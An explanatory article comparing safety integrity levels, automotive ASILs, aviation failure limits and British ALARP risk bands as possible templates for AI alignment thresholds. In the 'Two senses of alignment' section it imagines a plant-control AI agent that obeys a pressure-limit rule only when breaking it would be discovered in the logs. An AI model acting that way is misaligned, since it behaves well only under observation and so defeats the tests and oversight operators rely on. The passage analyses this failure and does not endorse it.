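# Safety Integrity Levels and Tolerable Failure Rates as Templates for AI Alignment Thresholds

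## What are functional safety, integrity levels and alignment?

Functional safety is the part of a machine's overall safety that depends on a device responding correctly to its inputs, such as a guard that stops a blade or a valve that shuts before a tank bursts. Engineers can't build a device that never fails, so they work to an integrity level, a grade that sets how reliably the device must act. They set a higher level where a failure would do more harm. The best-known scale is in IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4. Carmakers use a standard based on it, ISO 26262, whose automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A up to D.

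AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. Nobody can show that a capable AI system will never do harm, but companies and governments still have to decide whether to use one, and for what. Someone has to decide how rare failures must be and what evidence would show that they are that rare. Safety engineers faced the same problem with valves, brakes and railway signals, and developed integrity levels in response.

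### A pressure vessel and its valve

In a chemical plant, a pump might feed gas into a steel vessel. If the pump keeps running when it should stop, the pressure rises until the vessel bursts. To prevent this, the designers add a pressure sensor, a small computer that compares each reading with a limit, and a valve that closes the feed line when a reading exceeds that limit.

The definitions in IEC 61508, reproduced in Fowler (2022), *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, can be applied to this arrangement. Harm means death, injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, which here is the gas under pressure. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so the risk is far greater when the vessel stands beside a works canteen than when it stands in a fenced desert compound, even though it is equally likely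 to burst in either place.

Tolerable risk is the risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society, so measuring the equipment can't determine it. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), an International Labour Organization text that dates from the standard's drafting years, lists some of the factors that influence tolerable risk: the law, the regulator's guidance, talks between the parties involved, and the views of the people exposed to the danger. The standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, which does not require zero risk.

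The safety function is the action that prevents or limits the hazard's effects, here closing the feed line when the pressure passes the limit. IEC (2022) gives a similar example, written as an engineer would specify it, in which valve Y opens within 2 seconds when the pressure in vessel X reaches 2.6 bar. IEC's valve lets gas out, while the one here keeps gas from coming in. A demand is an occasion that requires the function to act. For the vessel, a demand might come once in several years, and because the valve doesn't move in between, it can seize up without anyone noticing. Other safety functions, such as a limiter on a motor's speed, work more or less all the time.

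Thicker steel would also make the vessel safer, but it would not count as functional safety because the wall does not respond to anything. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005) illustrates the distinction with an electric motor. A heat sensor that cuts the power before the motor overheats is functional safety, while insulation that withstands the heat is not, though both protect against the same hazard. The IEC document also treats functional safety as only one of several methods and gives priority to eliminating hazards through design.

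Every safety function has a requirement for what it must do, which engineers get from a hazard analysis, and a requirement for how likely it must be to work, which they get from a risk assessment. The 2005 report gives the example of a hinged cover over a rotating blade. The hazard analysis might show that lifting the cover by more than 5 millimetres must trigger a brake that stops the blade within a second. How dependable the brake must be depends on whether the operator would lose a hand or only be bruised if it failed, and on whether staff lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month.

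Fowler complains that safety assessors in parts of the rail and air traffic industries concentrate on the reliability requirement and neglect the functional one. A valve that closes on every demand is useless if it takes ten seconds and the steel tears in five. Even a fast, perfectly reliable valve leaves some risk, since a fire under the vessel will raise the pressure with the feed line shut. A valve that closes at the wrong moment also creates a new danger, perhaps by starving another process of gas it needs. Fowler concludes that an analysis of how a safety function fails is not enough to determine whether the whole plant is tolerably safe.

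The integrity level grades only the reliability requirement. Each SIL corresponds to a range of failure probabilities, and the engineer picks the level that would reduce the risk to a tolerable one. The level applies to the safety function, not to any piece of equipment. Engineers sometimes refer to a "SIL 2 valve", but according to a note in the standard, this can only mean a valve capable of supporting functions up to SIL 2. If that valve is fitted to the wrong vessel and the computer is set to the wrong limit, it does not provide a SIL 2 safety function.

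### Random and systematic failure

The valve can fail in two different ways. The first is a random hardware failure, such as its spring corroding until it snaps. Parts degrade at different rates, so an engineer can't predict when a particular spring will break, but with records on thousands of identical springs can estimate the average failure rate quite accurately.

Or the programmer may have typed 26 bar where the specification called for 2.6. Nothing has worn out, but the valve will stay open every time the pressure passes 2.6 bar, and so will the valve in every other plant that runs the program. This is a systematic failure, one that comes from an error in specification, design, construction or use. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, its defining feature is that it recurs whenever the triggering circumstances do. The Encyclopaedia also defines any failure of a safety system that does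 not come from random hardware breakdown as systematic.

Spare equipment protects well against faults like corroded springs, but it helps very little when both copies share the same mistake. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, traces the loss to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4, which had different requirements. The software produced a number too large for its 16-bit format, and the active navigation unit shut down. The backup unit had already shut down for the same reason, because it ran identical software on identical hardware.

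Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), studied 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. According to IEC's summary, the primary cause was a faulty specification in 44 per cent of them. Adding errors in design, implementation, installation and commissioning brings the share caused by faults built in before the equipment entered service to more than 60 per cent. Reliability statistics on springs and switches would not have caught these faults. The sample is small, however, and a collection of incidents cannot give a failure rate.

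Integrity levels exist largely because of systematic failures. By IEC's account, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, but systematic failures became more important as equipment grew more complex, and this led to the idea of a SIL. Software does not wear out, as Carrone points out, so all its faults are systematic, and adding up the failure rates of components does not measure them. A SIL therefore sets both a target failure rate, which is how outsiders tend to know it, and the rigour required of developers, using tables of methods and management practices that grow more demanding from SIL 1 to SIL 4.

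### Where the two standards came from

Older protective systems were hardwired from relays and other parts simple enough for engineers to predict their performance with some confidence. During the 1980s plant owners increasingly turned to programmable electronics, which offered better functions and lower lifetime costs. The early results were often poor. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists inadequate safety requirements, inadequate software validation procedures, and documents that nobody had properly checked against the actual plant. HSE issued a booklet on microprocessors in industry in 1981 and fuller guidelines in 1987. According to Brazendale (1995), the response to those guidelines showed a demand for one general standard, which led to the IEC draft. IEC published the seven parts of the first edition in 1998 and 2000. The second edition, IEC (2010), is still current. Voting on the first part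 of the third edition closes on 13 November 2026, according to its catalogue entry, IEC (2026), which also mentions a clarification on artificial intelligence in the scope. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page puts publication in early 2027.

IEC 61508 is a general standard that particular industries adapt. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted it to electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles as ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018). The first edition, ISO (2011), applied to series-production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms. The second, ISO (2018), added requirements for motorcycles.

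### Two senses of alignment

Suppose the owner of the pressure vessel hands the night shift to an AI agent, a program built on a trained model that can read the instruments, set the pump's speed and message staff. It has instructions not to raise the pressure limit without an engineer's signature, and over a thousand nights it never does.

The agent is aligned on this point in the behavioural sense, because its actions meet the stated requirement. A behavioural failure would be any action or output that breached the requirement, whatever the cause inside the model.

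The motivational sense concerns why the agent acts as it does. Training may have given it a stable disposition to leave such decisions to the engineers. Or training may have rewarded high output but punished changes to the limit only when somebody read the logs, so that the agent leaves the limit alone only when a change would be discovered. The two agents would produce the same records over the thousand nights but would act differently on the night the logging server went down.

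Words such as "motive" and "reason" are an awkward fit for a program, and researchers disagree about how literally to take them. The distinction holds even on a less literal reading, because some mechanism inside the model produces the good behaviour, and that mechanism either would or would not keep producing it in untested conditions.

Neither sense implies the other. An agent with all the right dispositions can misread a gauge and burst the vessel, and an agent with bad ones may never cause an accident because the situation that would lead to one never arises. Only the agent's behaviour affects the people in the canteen, so its motivation matters to them as a guide to how it will behave, especially in situations the tests didn't cover.

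The mistyped limit poses a milder version of the same difficulty. A plant where the pressure never goes above 2 bar will run for years with 26 in the program, and its clean record will be no evidence about what happens at 3 bar. But a typing error doesn't depend on whether an inspector is present. If a misaligned agent's failures did, which is possible, tests would be biased toward too much confidence.

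Under the ILO Encyclopaedia's definition, nearly every behavioural failure of an AI system is systematic, because it comes from training, specification or use rather than from a worn part. But many models choose their outputs partly by chance, so the same request may go wrong once in a thousand tries, which looks much like a random failure in the statistics.

### When is a system aligned enough?

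Carrone writes that over the two decades before 2016, safety engineers stopped treating systems as either safe or unsafe and came to accept a continuum "between absolute safety and certain catastrophe", measured by risk. Carrone is writing about particle accelerators rather than AI, but a similar change is possible in how people think about alignment. People often describe an AI system as simply aligned or misaligned, whereas calling it aligned enough for a certain use treats alignment as a matter of degree.

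The phrase "for a certain use" matters because the same model can expose people to different harms in different jobs. It might be fit to draft letters but unfit to control a pump. IEC 61508 handles this by tying the level to a function in a setting. Likewise, a claim that a model had reached "alignment level 3" would mean little until someone named the job, the hazard, and what the model must do or refrain from doing. "Enough" also depends on what risk is tolerable, which the model's developers could not settle alone, just as the valve's makers could not.

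It is unclear how much of this method can be applied to AI alignment. The graded requirements look easiest to transfer, because demanding more where failure would do more harm takes only a rough ranking of harms. Numerical failure rates are much harder to transfer. They require a definition of failure, a count of the demands on the system, enough observed demands to estimate a rate, and the assumption that one failure does not bring many others with it. A valve comes close to meeting these conditions. An AI agent that writes free text, runs in many copies at once and deals with people trying to provoke it may meet none of them. IEC 61508 also leaves most of the problem of deliberate attack to separate security standards.

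That leaves the evidence rules, which set how carefully developers must specify, build, check and review a system at each grade. Engineers devised them for faults whose frequency nobody could measure, which is roughly the position with AI. But those faults were in systems that people design to a written specification, where a reviewer can trace a requirement to the part of the design that meets it. Developers of a trained model instead choose the data and the training method, and the model's behaviour results from the training.

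## How does a safety standard turn a hazard into a required failure rate?

IEC 61508 provides a method for working out how reliable a safety function must be. Engineers estimate how often the harm would occur without the function, compare that with how often people would tolerate it, and make the function reliable enough to bring the first rate down to the second. According to IEC's explanatory notes, which the automation company Omron has republished, the standard does not set an integrity requirement for any particular application, so it contains no list of levels for boilers, cranes or pressure vessels.

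Suppose the pressure in the vessel passes the limit once in ten years. With no shut-off valve, the vessel bursts once in ten years. With a valve that fails to close on one demand in a hundred, it bursts once in a thousand years. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the relationship as

h = d × PFDavg

where h is the hazard rate (how often the hazard gets past the protection), d is the demand rate, and PFDavg is the average probability that the function fails when a demand comes. To find the requirement, the engineer puts the tolerable rate in place of h and solves for PFDavg, which comes to h / d.

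This step is a division, although engineers often describe it as subtracting the tolerable risk from the unprotected risk. The ratio d / h is the risk reduction factor, the number of times rarer the accident has to become. (Omron's text uses that name for the inverse, h / d.) In an example from IEC, a safety function with a risk reduction factor of 80 reduces the frequency of an accident that kills one person from about once every 10 years to about once every 800 years, but does not make the accident less deadly.

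Electronic systems rarely have to provide all of the required risk reduction. HSE's *Control systems* describes sharing the safety functions among electronic systems, other technology and external measures. In a chemical plant, the other technology might be a mechanical relief valve, and the external measure might be a bund, which is a wall that contains spills. The SIL covers only the electronic systems' share of the risk reduction.

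### The two SIL scales

IEC 61508 measures reliability in two ways, depending on how often the function has to act.

| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
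| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

Each level is ten times stricter than the one below it. The limits at both ends of the hourly scale match HSE's. A plant owner who claims a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for a control system, to show that the risk is tolerable, has to treat that system as a safety system, and nobody may claim a rate below 10⁻⁹. HSE's limit on the low-demand scale is 10⁻⁶, which conflicts with the 100,000-fold maximum in IEC's bands.

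Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) lists the standard's three modes of operation. In low demand mode, the function acts only on demand, at most once a year. In high demand mode, it also acts only on demand, but more than once a year. In continuous mode, the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation, as a furnace's burner control does.

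The two scales differ because a failure has different consequences in each case. A shut-off valve that seizes in March does no harm if the pressure stays normal until a technician frees it in June. A burner control failure puts the furnace in danger immediately, so the hazard rate is the rate of dangerous failures, regardless of the demand rate. The scales agree at about one demand a year. At that rate, a function that fails on one demand in ten lets through 0.1 hazards a year. Since a year has 8,760 hours, that is about 10⁻⁵ an hour, the upper limit of SIL 1 on both scales.

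For the low-demand valve, the probability of failure depends on how often somebody tests it. If the valve seizes at a constant rate λ and technicians test it every T hours, it will on average have been stuck for half the interval when they discover the fault, so PFDavg is roughly λT / 2. A valve that seizes once in a million hours and has a yearly test comes out at about 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 band. With a monthly test, the same valve comes out at about 0.0004, which is in the SIL 3 band. (SIL 3 also demands more of the design and the development process, so frequent testing would not be enough on its own.)

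This is one reason fitting a "SIL 2 valve" does not guarantee a SIL 2 function. HSE wants manufacturers that quote a SIL for a part to state the test interval and the other assumptions behind it.

### Layers of protection

Suppose the pressure passes the limit 0.2 times a year, or once in five years, and the tolerable frequency for a burst, which depends on what society will accept, is once in 100,000 years. The vessel also has a spring-loaded relief valve that vents gas when the pressure gets too high, but it fails to open one time in ten.

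The relief valve cuts the frequency of bursts from 0.2 to 0.02 a year. The tolerable frequency is 0.00001 a year, and dividing that by 0.02 gives 0.0005. The shut-off function may therefore fail at most 5 times in 10,000 demands, which is SIL 3. Without the relief valve, it could fail only 5 times in 100,000 demands, which is SIL 4. If the relief valve failed only once in 100 demands, SIL 2 would be enough.

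Chemical engineers call this procedure layers of protection analysis, or LOPA. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, sets out a fuller version for tanks that might overflow, as a petrol tank had at Buncefield. In simplified notation, the frequency of harm is

f = Σ (initiating frequency × enabling conditions × PFD of each layer × conditional modifiers)

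An initiating event is anything that could start the accident, such as a faulty level gauge or a worker sending fuel to the wrong tank. An enabling condition must also be present for the accident to happen. For example, a tank can overflow only while it is filling. Conditional modifiers are the probabilities that the accident causes the harm in question, such as the probability that the vapour ignites and that somebody is close enough to die. Analysts add up the resulting frequencies for all the initiating events and compare the total with the target. The gap between the two sets the SIL of the new safety function.

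The vessel's 0.2 demands a year might come from two initiating events. One is a failure of the ordinary control system, for which the guidance does not let analysts assume a rate below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about 0.09 a year. The other is human error. If staff also fill the vessel by hand 11 times a year and get it wrong one time in a hundred, that adds 0.11. Analysts who overlooked the manual filling would start from 0.09 and wrongly conclude that SIL 2 was enough. The guidance cites an HSE review of a sample of these analyses, which found that they had not identified initiating events comprehensively and so may have underestimated the demand on the protection.

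Modifiers can also lower the required level. If the target concerns deaths rather than bursts, and the canteen beside the vessel is empty three quarters of the time, the permitted failure probability rises from 0.0005 to 0.002, and the requirement drops from SIL 3 to SIL 2. This calculation no longer holds if the canteen extends its hours. The guidance similarly warns against taking too much credit for operating patterns, such as how many times a year staff fill a tank, because they can change without anyone revisiting the analysis.

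An operator who responds to an alarm can also count as a layer. HSE typically assumes the operator will fail one time in ten, or one time in a hundred where the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms and training. This limits how much safety anyone can claim from human oversight, even where the operator has a clear alarm and a simple action to take, and a person supervising an AI agent often has neither.

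This multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently. If the pump's controller and the shut-off valve read the same pressure sensor, a stuck sensor both causes the demand and stops the valve from responding.

### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

A car encounters too many driving situations for engineers to estimate a hazard frequency in each. ISO 26262 instead uses three ratings, which engineers look up in a table.

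Severity (S) is how badly the failure could hurt someone. S1 means light or moderate injuries, S2 means severe injuries that people will probably survive, and S3 means injuries that are fatal or that people may not survive. Exposure (E) is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability (C) is how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm, from C1 (simply controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Each rating also has a class 0, for hazards that need no ASIL. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reproduced the table below in a study of automated lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in its lane.

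| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

QM, or quality management, means that the carmaker's ordinary quality process is enough. The table's ratings follow the sum of the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Only one of the 36 combinations gives ASIL D. A fault that could kill can still be rated QM if the dangerous situation is rare and the driver can easily deal with it, though NHTSA points out that the rating does not make the hazard any less severe.

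None of the three ratings covers how often the electronics fail, because the ASIL limits that. The committee that wrote the standard decided what was tolerable when it filled in the table's cells, so the engineer does not choose a tolerable frequency, whereas the owner of the pressure vessel had to.

The lane-centring study applies the ratings to two faults. In the first, the system steers too little and the car drifts out of its lane. The analysts consider this at 100 to 130 kilometres an hour on a divided highway, where the car could hit a rigid object beside the road. They rate the severity S3, and the exposure E4 because cars spend more than a tenth of their operating time in this situation. If the driver has stopped paying attention, they rate the controllability C3, and the table gives ASIL D. They cite research in which a disengaged driver took about 0.7 seconds to begin steering after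 a warning, and other studies in which the driver's attention took around 10 seconds to return to the road. For cars designed to keep the driver engaged, the same fault gets only ASIL B.

In the second fault, the system steers too much. On an undivided road this could cause a head-on collision, and the study assigns ASIL D even when the driver is attentive, presumably because a sudden swerve leaves little time to react. The analysts rated each fault across 48 driving situations, and under ISO 26262 the worst result becomes the ASIL for the hazard.

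The ASIL therefore depends on the driver as well as the electronics. It also depends on which system the engineers are analysing. NHTSA gives the example of a car that turns unexpectedly. When the brakes cause the turn, engineers assume that the driver can still steer, so the ASIL may be lower than when the steering causes it.

Controllability is much harder to rate when nobody is driving. The study found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 for highly automated cars, some of which may have no steering wheel or pedals, and it rated all such cases C3, the strictest controllability rating. By the same reasoning, an unsupervised AI agent would be rated C3 for any harm that nobody could step in to prevent.

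### Hardware targets and splitting an ASIL

The ASIL sets how rigorously the carmaker must develop the system and how well its hardware must perform. A single-point fault defeats the safety goal by itself. A latent fault has no effect until another fault occurs. For example, a broken clock monitor matters only once the clock malfunctions. The hardware must tolerate or detect a minimum share of each type, weighted by how likely the faults are. Infineon gives the targets for single-point faults, and *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5* gives those for latent faults.

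| Share of faults covered | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point faults | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent faults | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |

Carmakers can meet a further requirement by showing that the hardware's overall failure rate is low enough. For ASIL D, *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* gives a target of less than one failure per hundred million hours. Renesas gives the same target as 10 FIT, the unit chipmakers use for failures per billion hours. At that rate, one car would average one failure in more than 11,000 years of continuous driving. A million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, could together have up to three such failures a year and still meet the target. The target covers only random hardware failures, not programming mistakes.

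Developing everything to ASIL D is expensive, and ISO 26262 lets engineers split the requirement, which it calls ASIL decomposition. For example, to prevent a car from steering too much, engineers could build a main controller and a separate monitor that cuts the steering force, each able to prevent the swerve without the other. Each then needs only ASIL B, written "ASIL B(D)" to record the original requirement. A split into C and A is also allowed. If A to D count as 1 to 4, the two parts must add up to the original level.

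The split is valid only if no single cause can defeat both channels. Two identical computers running the same program would not qualify, as the failure of the Ariane 5 navigation units shows. The two channels together must still meet the ASIL D hardware failure target.

Engineers can make the same kind of split for the pressure vessel. Two independent shut-off functions that each fail 2 times in 100 demands would both fail 4 times in 10,000, within the limit of 5 in 10,000. On this calculation alone, two SIL 1 functions could replace one SIL 3 function.

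### One catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades system failures on airliners by their effect and sets stricter probability limits for more severe effects. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that causes passengers physical discomfort may have an average probability on the order of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The limit falls to 10⁻⁵ for failures that could cause physical distress or possibly injuries, and to 10⁻⁷ for those that could seriously injure or kill a small number of people. For a catastrophic failure condition, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, the limit is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

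According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the one-in-a-billion figure comes from an overall objective of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million flight hours. Assuming that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or less than one occurrence per billion flight hours.

The figure therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft. Suppose a thousand aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours. At the limit, any one catastrophic condition would be expected to occur 0.06 times over the life of the fleet, so it would probably never happen. If all hundred conditions were at the limit, however, the fleet would be expected to have about six accidents. A target of one in a billion can sound far safer than it is when the number of failure conditions is left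 out.

The FAA treats these numbers as guidelines. Meeting them is some evidence of compliance but not necessarily enough, and a calculation alone generally can't show that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough. Where engineers can't test every state of a complex system, the FAA accepts methods that require more rigorous development when the possible harm is worse.

The FAA exempts certain escape equipment and the emergency lighting from the probability rule. Evacuations vary so much that it could not define scenarios in which a manufacturer could show that this equipment met a numerical target. It requires particular design features or specific reliability tests instead. A similar approach may suit AI failures that nobody can define well enough to count.

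## How is a tolerable level of risk chosen?

The pressure vessel's shut-off valve needed SIL 3 because the owner's target was one burst in 100,000 years, and a different target could have given a different level. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares limits in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries, and identifies three main ways regulators set them. Some look at the risks people already accept in ordinary activities such as driving. Most copy a limit from another industry or country. A few, mainly in shipping, systematically weigh costs against benefits. The British scheme draws on all three.

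### The British three-band scheme

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear plants. He thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that people had too little information to understand how regulators judged nuclear safety. HSE published the guidelines in 1988 and later extended the scheme to other workplace hazards in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

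HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they are willing to live with it for some benefit and are confident that somebody is controlling it properly. A risk can be tolerable even if not everyone exposed agrees to it.

| Band | Yearly risk of death, workers | Yearly risk of death, public | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 | The activity must change or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
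| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | The owner must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | below 1 in a million | Regulators rarely press for more, but the owner must still take reasonably practicable measures |

The lowest boundary, an added risk of death of 1 in a million per year, comes from a comparison with everyday life. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying in a given year is about 1 in 100, so the added risk increases it by one ten-thousandth. HSE sets the upper limit for the public ten times lower than the limit for workers because it applies to people on whom others impose a risk "in the wider interest of society". The upper limits are based on fairness, since no benefit to others normally justifies exposing a person to more risk than that. Below them,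 the decision depends mostly on whether a further reduction is worth its cost.

The upper limits rarely affect decisions, because HSE derived them for the activities that are hardest to control and most British industries do much better. In 1999–2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 390,000 in services. A separate limit covers accidents that kill many people at once. HSE describes its figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense, but Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that practitioners often get them wrong.

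Meeting a limit does not end the owner's duty. Suppose a cook spends a quarter of the time in the canteen beside the pressure vessel and would certainly die if the vessel burst during that time. At one burst per 100,000 years, the cook's risk of death is 2.5 in a million per year. That is far below the unacceptable band but still in the middle band, so the owner has to keep looking for risk reductions worth making.

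### How much must the owner spend?

The phrase "reasonably practicable" had a legal meaning long before HSE drew its bands. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner was killed when the side of an underground roadway fell on him. The Court of Appeal held that the mine's owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. According to the judgment, as quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the owner can leave the risk in place only by proving "a gross disproportion" between the two. A safeguard is therefore compulsory even if the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk.

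HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years and has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. HSE puts a value, in 2003 prices, on preventing each kind of casualty.

| Casualties in the explosion | Value of preventing each | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| 40 permanent injuries | £207,200 | £2,072 |
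| 100 serious injuries | £20,500 | £512 |
| 200 slight injuries | £300 | £15 |

The total is about £9,300. To turn this into a spending limit, the analyst multiplies it by a disproportion factor, which is the ratio of cost to benefit above which HSE would call the cost gross:

maximum spend = DF × f × T × Σ (n × v)

Here DF is the disproportion factor, f is the yearly frequency of the accident, T is the plant's lifetime, n is the number of casualties of each kind, and v is the value of preventing one casualty of that kind. HSE treats 10 as about the highest factor that is likely. At that factor, the company might have to spend up to £93,000 to eliminate the explosion risk.

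The sum looks small for 20 deaths because the explosion is so unlikely. Eliminating the risk would save an expected 0.005 lives over the plant's life. If the explosion were expected once in 10,000 years, the limit would rise to about £930,000. The £1.3 million figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk, and is not the price of anybody's life. At HSE's 2001 value of £1 million, cutting a person's chance of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth about £10 to that person.

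The factor matters as much as the casualty figures. In the example, a safeguard costing £50,000 would be compulsory with a factor of 10 but not with a factor of 3. HSE has no formula for choosing the factor. Its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb that HSE gave the Sizewell B inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public, and 10 for high ones.

HSE doesn't let the owner use such a calculation to excuse an intolerable risk, to avoid a specific legal duty, or to leave out established good practice unless an alternative is clearly at least as effective. HSE also warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, so a cost that narrowly exceeds the limit is weak evidence that the safeguard is unreasonable.

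### Three other rules

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". A new transport system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. Because only overall safety is compared, designers can trade one risk for another, so a driverless metro may have more accidents at the doors if a reduction in collisions makes up for them. The rule avoids any argument about the value of a life, but it needs a comparable predecessor. For an AI model, the obvious predecessor is the previous model. But a more capable model takes on jobs the old one could not do, and matching the old accident rate on the old jobs would not show how safe it is on the new ones.

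Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) is a German rule that limits the risk from a new technical system to a fraction of the lowest death rate of any age group. In developed countries that group is children of about 5 to 15, and the rule sets their death rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new system may add no more than about a twentieth of this, or 1 in 100,000 a year for any person, because the rule assumes that each person is exposed to around 20 technical systems. This limit is ten times stricter than HSE's upper limit for the public and ten times looser than its broadly acceptable level. If 200 AI products each used the full allowance, they could together add ten times the baseline death rate while each met the rule.

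A positive risk balance means that a machine causes less harm than the people it replaces. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted this condition in 2017, holding that the state could not justify licensing automated vehicles unless they were expected to cause less harm than human drivers. The result depends on which drivers are used for comparison. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car could be safer than average and still be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. Total harm could also fall while more cyclists die. The comparison works best where people already do the same job and somebody records their accidents, which is true of driving but not of much of what AI agents do.

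### Is ALARP too vague, too cheap or too strict?

Critics object that ALARP gives no clear stopping point. American nuclear rules contain a similar principle, "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to remove in 2026. In Federal News Network's *NRC seeks ‘clarity’ in revisiting decades-old radiation policies* (2026), Ho Nieh of the NRC compared ALARA to a road with a 55 mph limit and a further rule to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. Drivers, police officers and courts would all choose different speeds. He said the radiation dose limits would not change.

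The comparison leaves out the purpose of the open-ended duty, which is to keep operators reducing risk. A fixed limit gives an operator no reason to reduce a risk below it, even when doing so costs almost nothing, and it doesn't tighten when better equipment becomes available. The duty's vagueness also causes less trouble than Nieh's example suggests, at least in Britain, because established good practice settles most ordinary cases without calculation.

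Another worry is that ALARP invites companies to argue that safety is too expensive. The owner who would pay for a safeguard also estimates its cost and the risk it would remove, and has a motive to overstate the first and understate the second. HSE therefore lets the owner count only what the safeguard strictly needs, minus any savings it brings, and limits how far delayed production can be treated as a loss. Putting an explicit value on preventing a death can also raise spending. According to the UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance*, wider use of such values would increase risk reduction in some areas and curb it where the benefits do not justify the costs. These measures help little if the estimated accident frequency is wrong, because the whole estimated benefit is proportional to it.

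The nuclear industry makes the opposite complaint, that regulators keep demanding more. Nuclear Engineering International reports criticism that ALARP works as a ratchet, and that the resulting slow decisions discourage innovation. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report to the prime minister, called for the government, rather than individual regulators, to define how much risk is tolerable. In response, the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) cited a regulatory target of 0.02 millisieverts of radiation a year for members of the public. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, about 130 times as much.

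The government kept the three bands and the legal dose limits. It set up an expert panel to define the bands for the nuclear industry and promised a statutory definition of "grossly disproportionate". The panel was due to report by June 2026, but Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that the clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late. Lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers, in *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), ask how much the wider reforms might weaken regulatory independence.

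Fingleton's brief was to speed up nuclear projects without compromising safety, and he acknowledges that regulation is only one cause of their delays. His evidence more strongly suggests that regulators have applied the British scheme too cautiously in one industry than that the scheme itself is faulty. The nuclear industry also has an excellent safety record and very few builders, so it is a poor guide to what would happen in a young industry with fierce competition.

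### Who bears the risk from AI?

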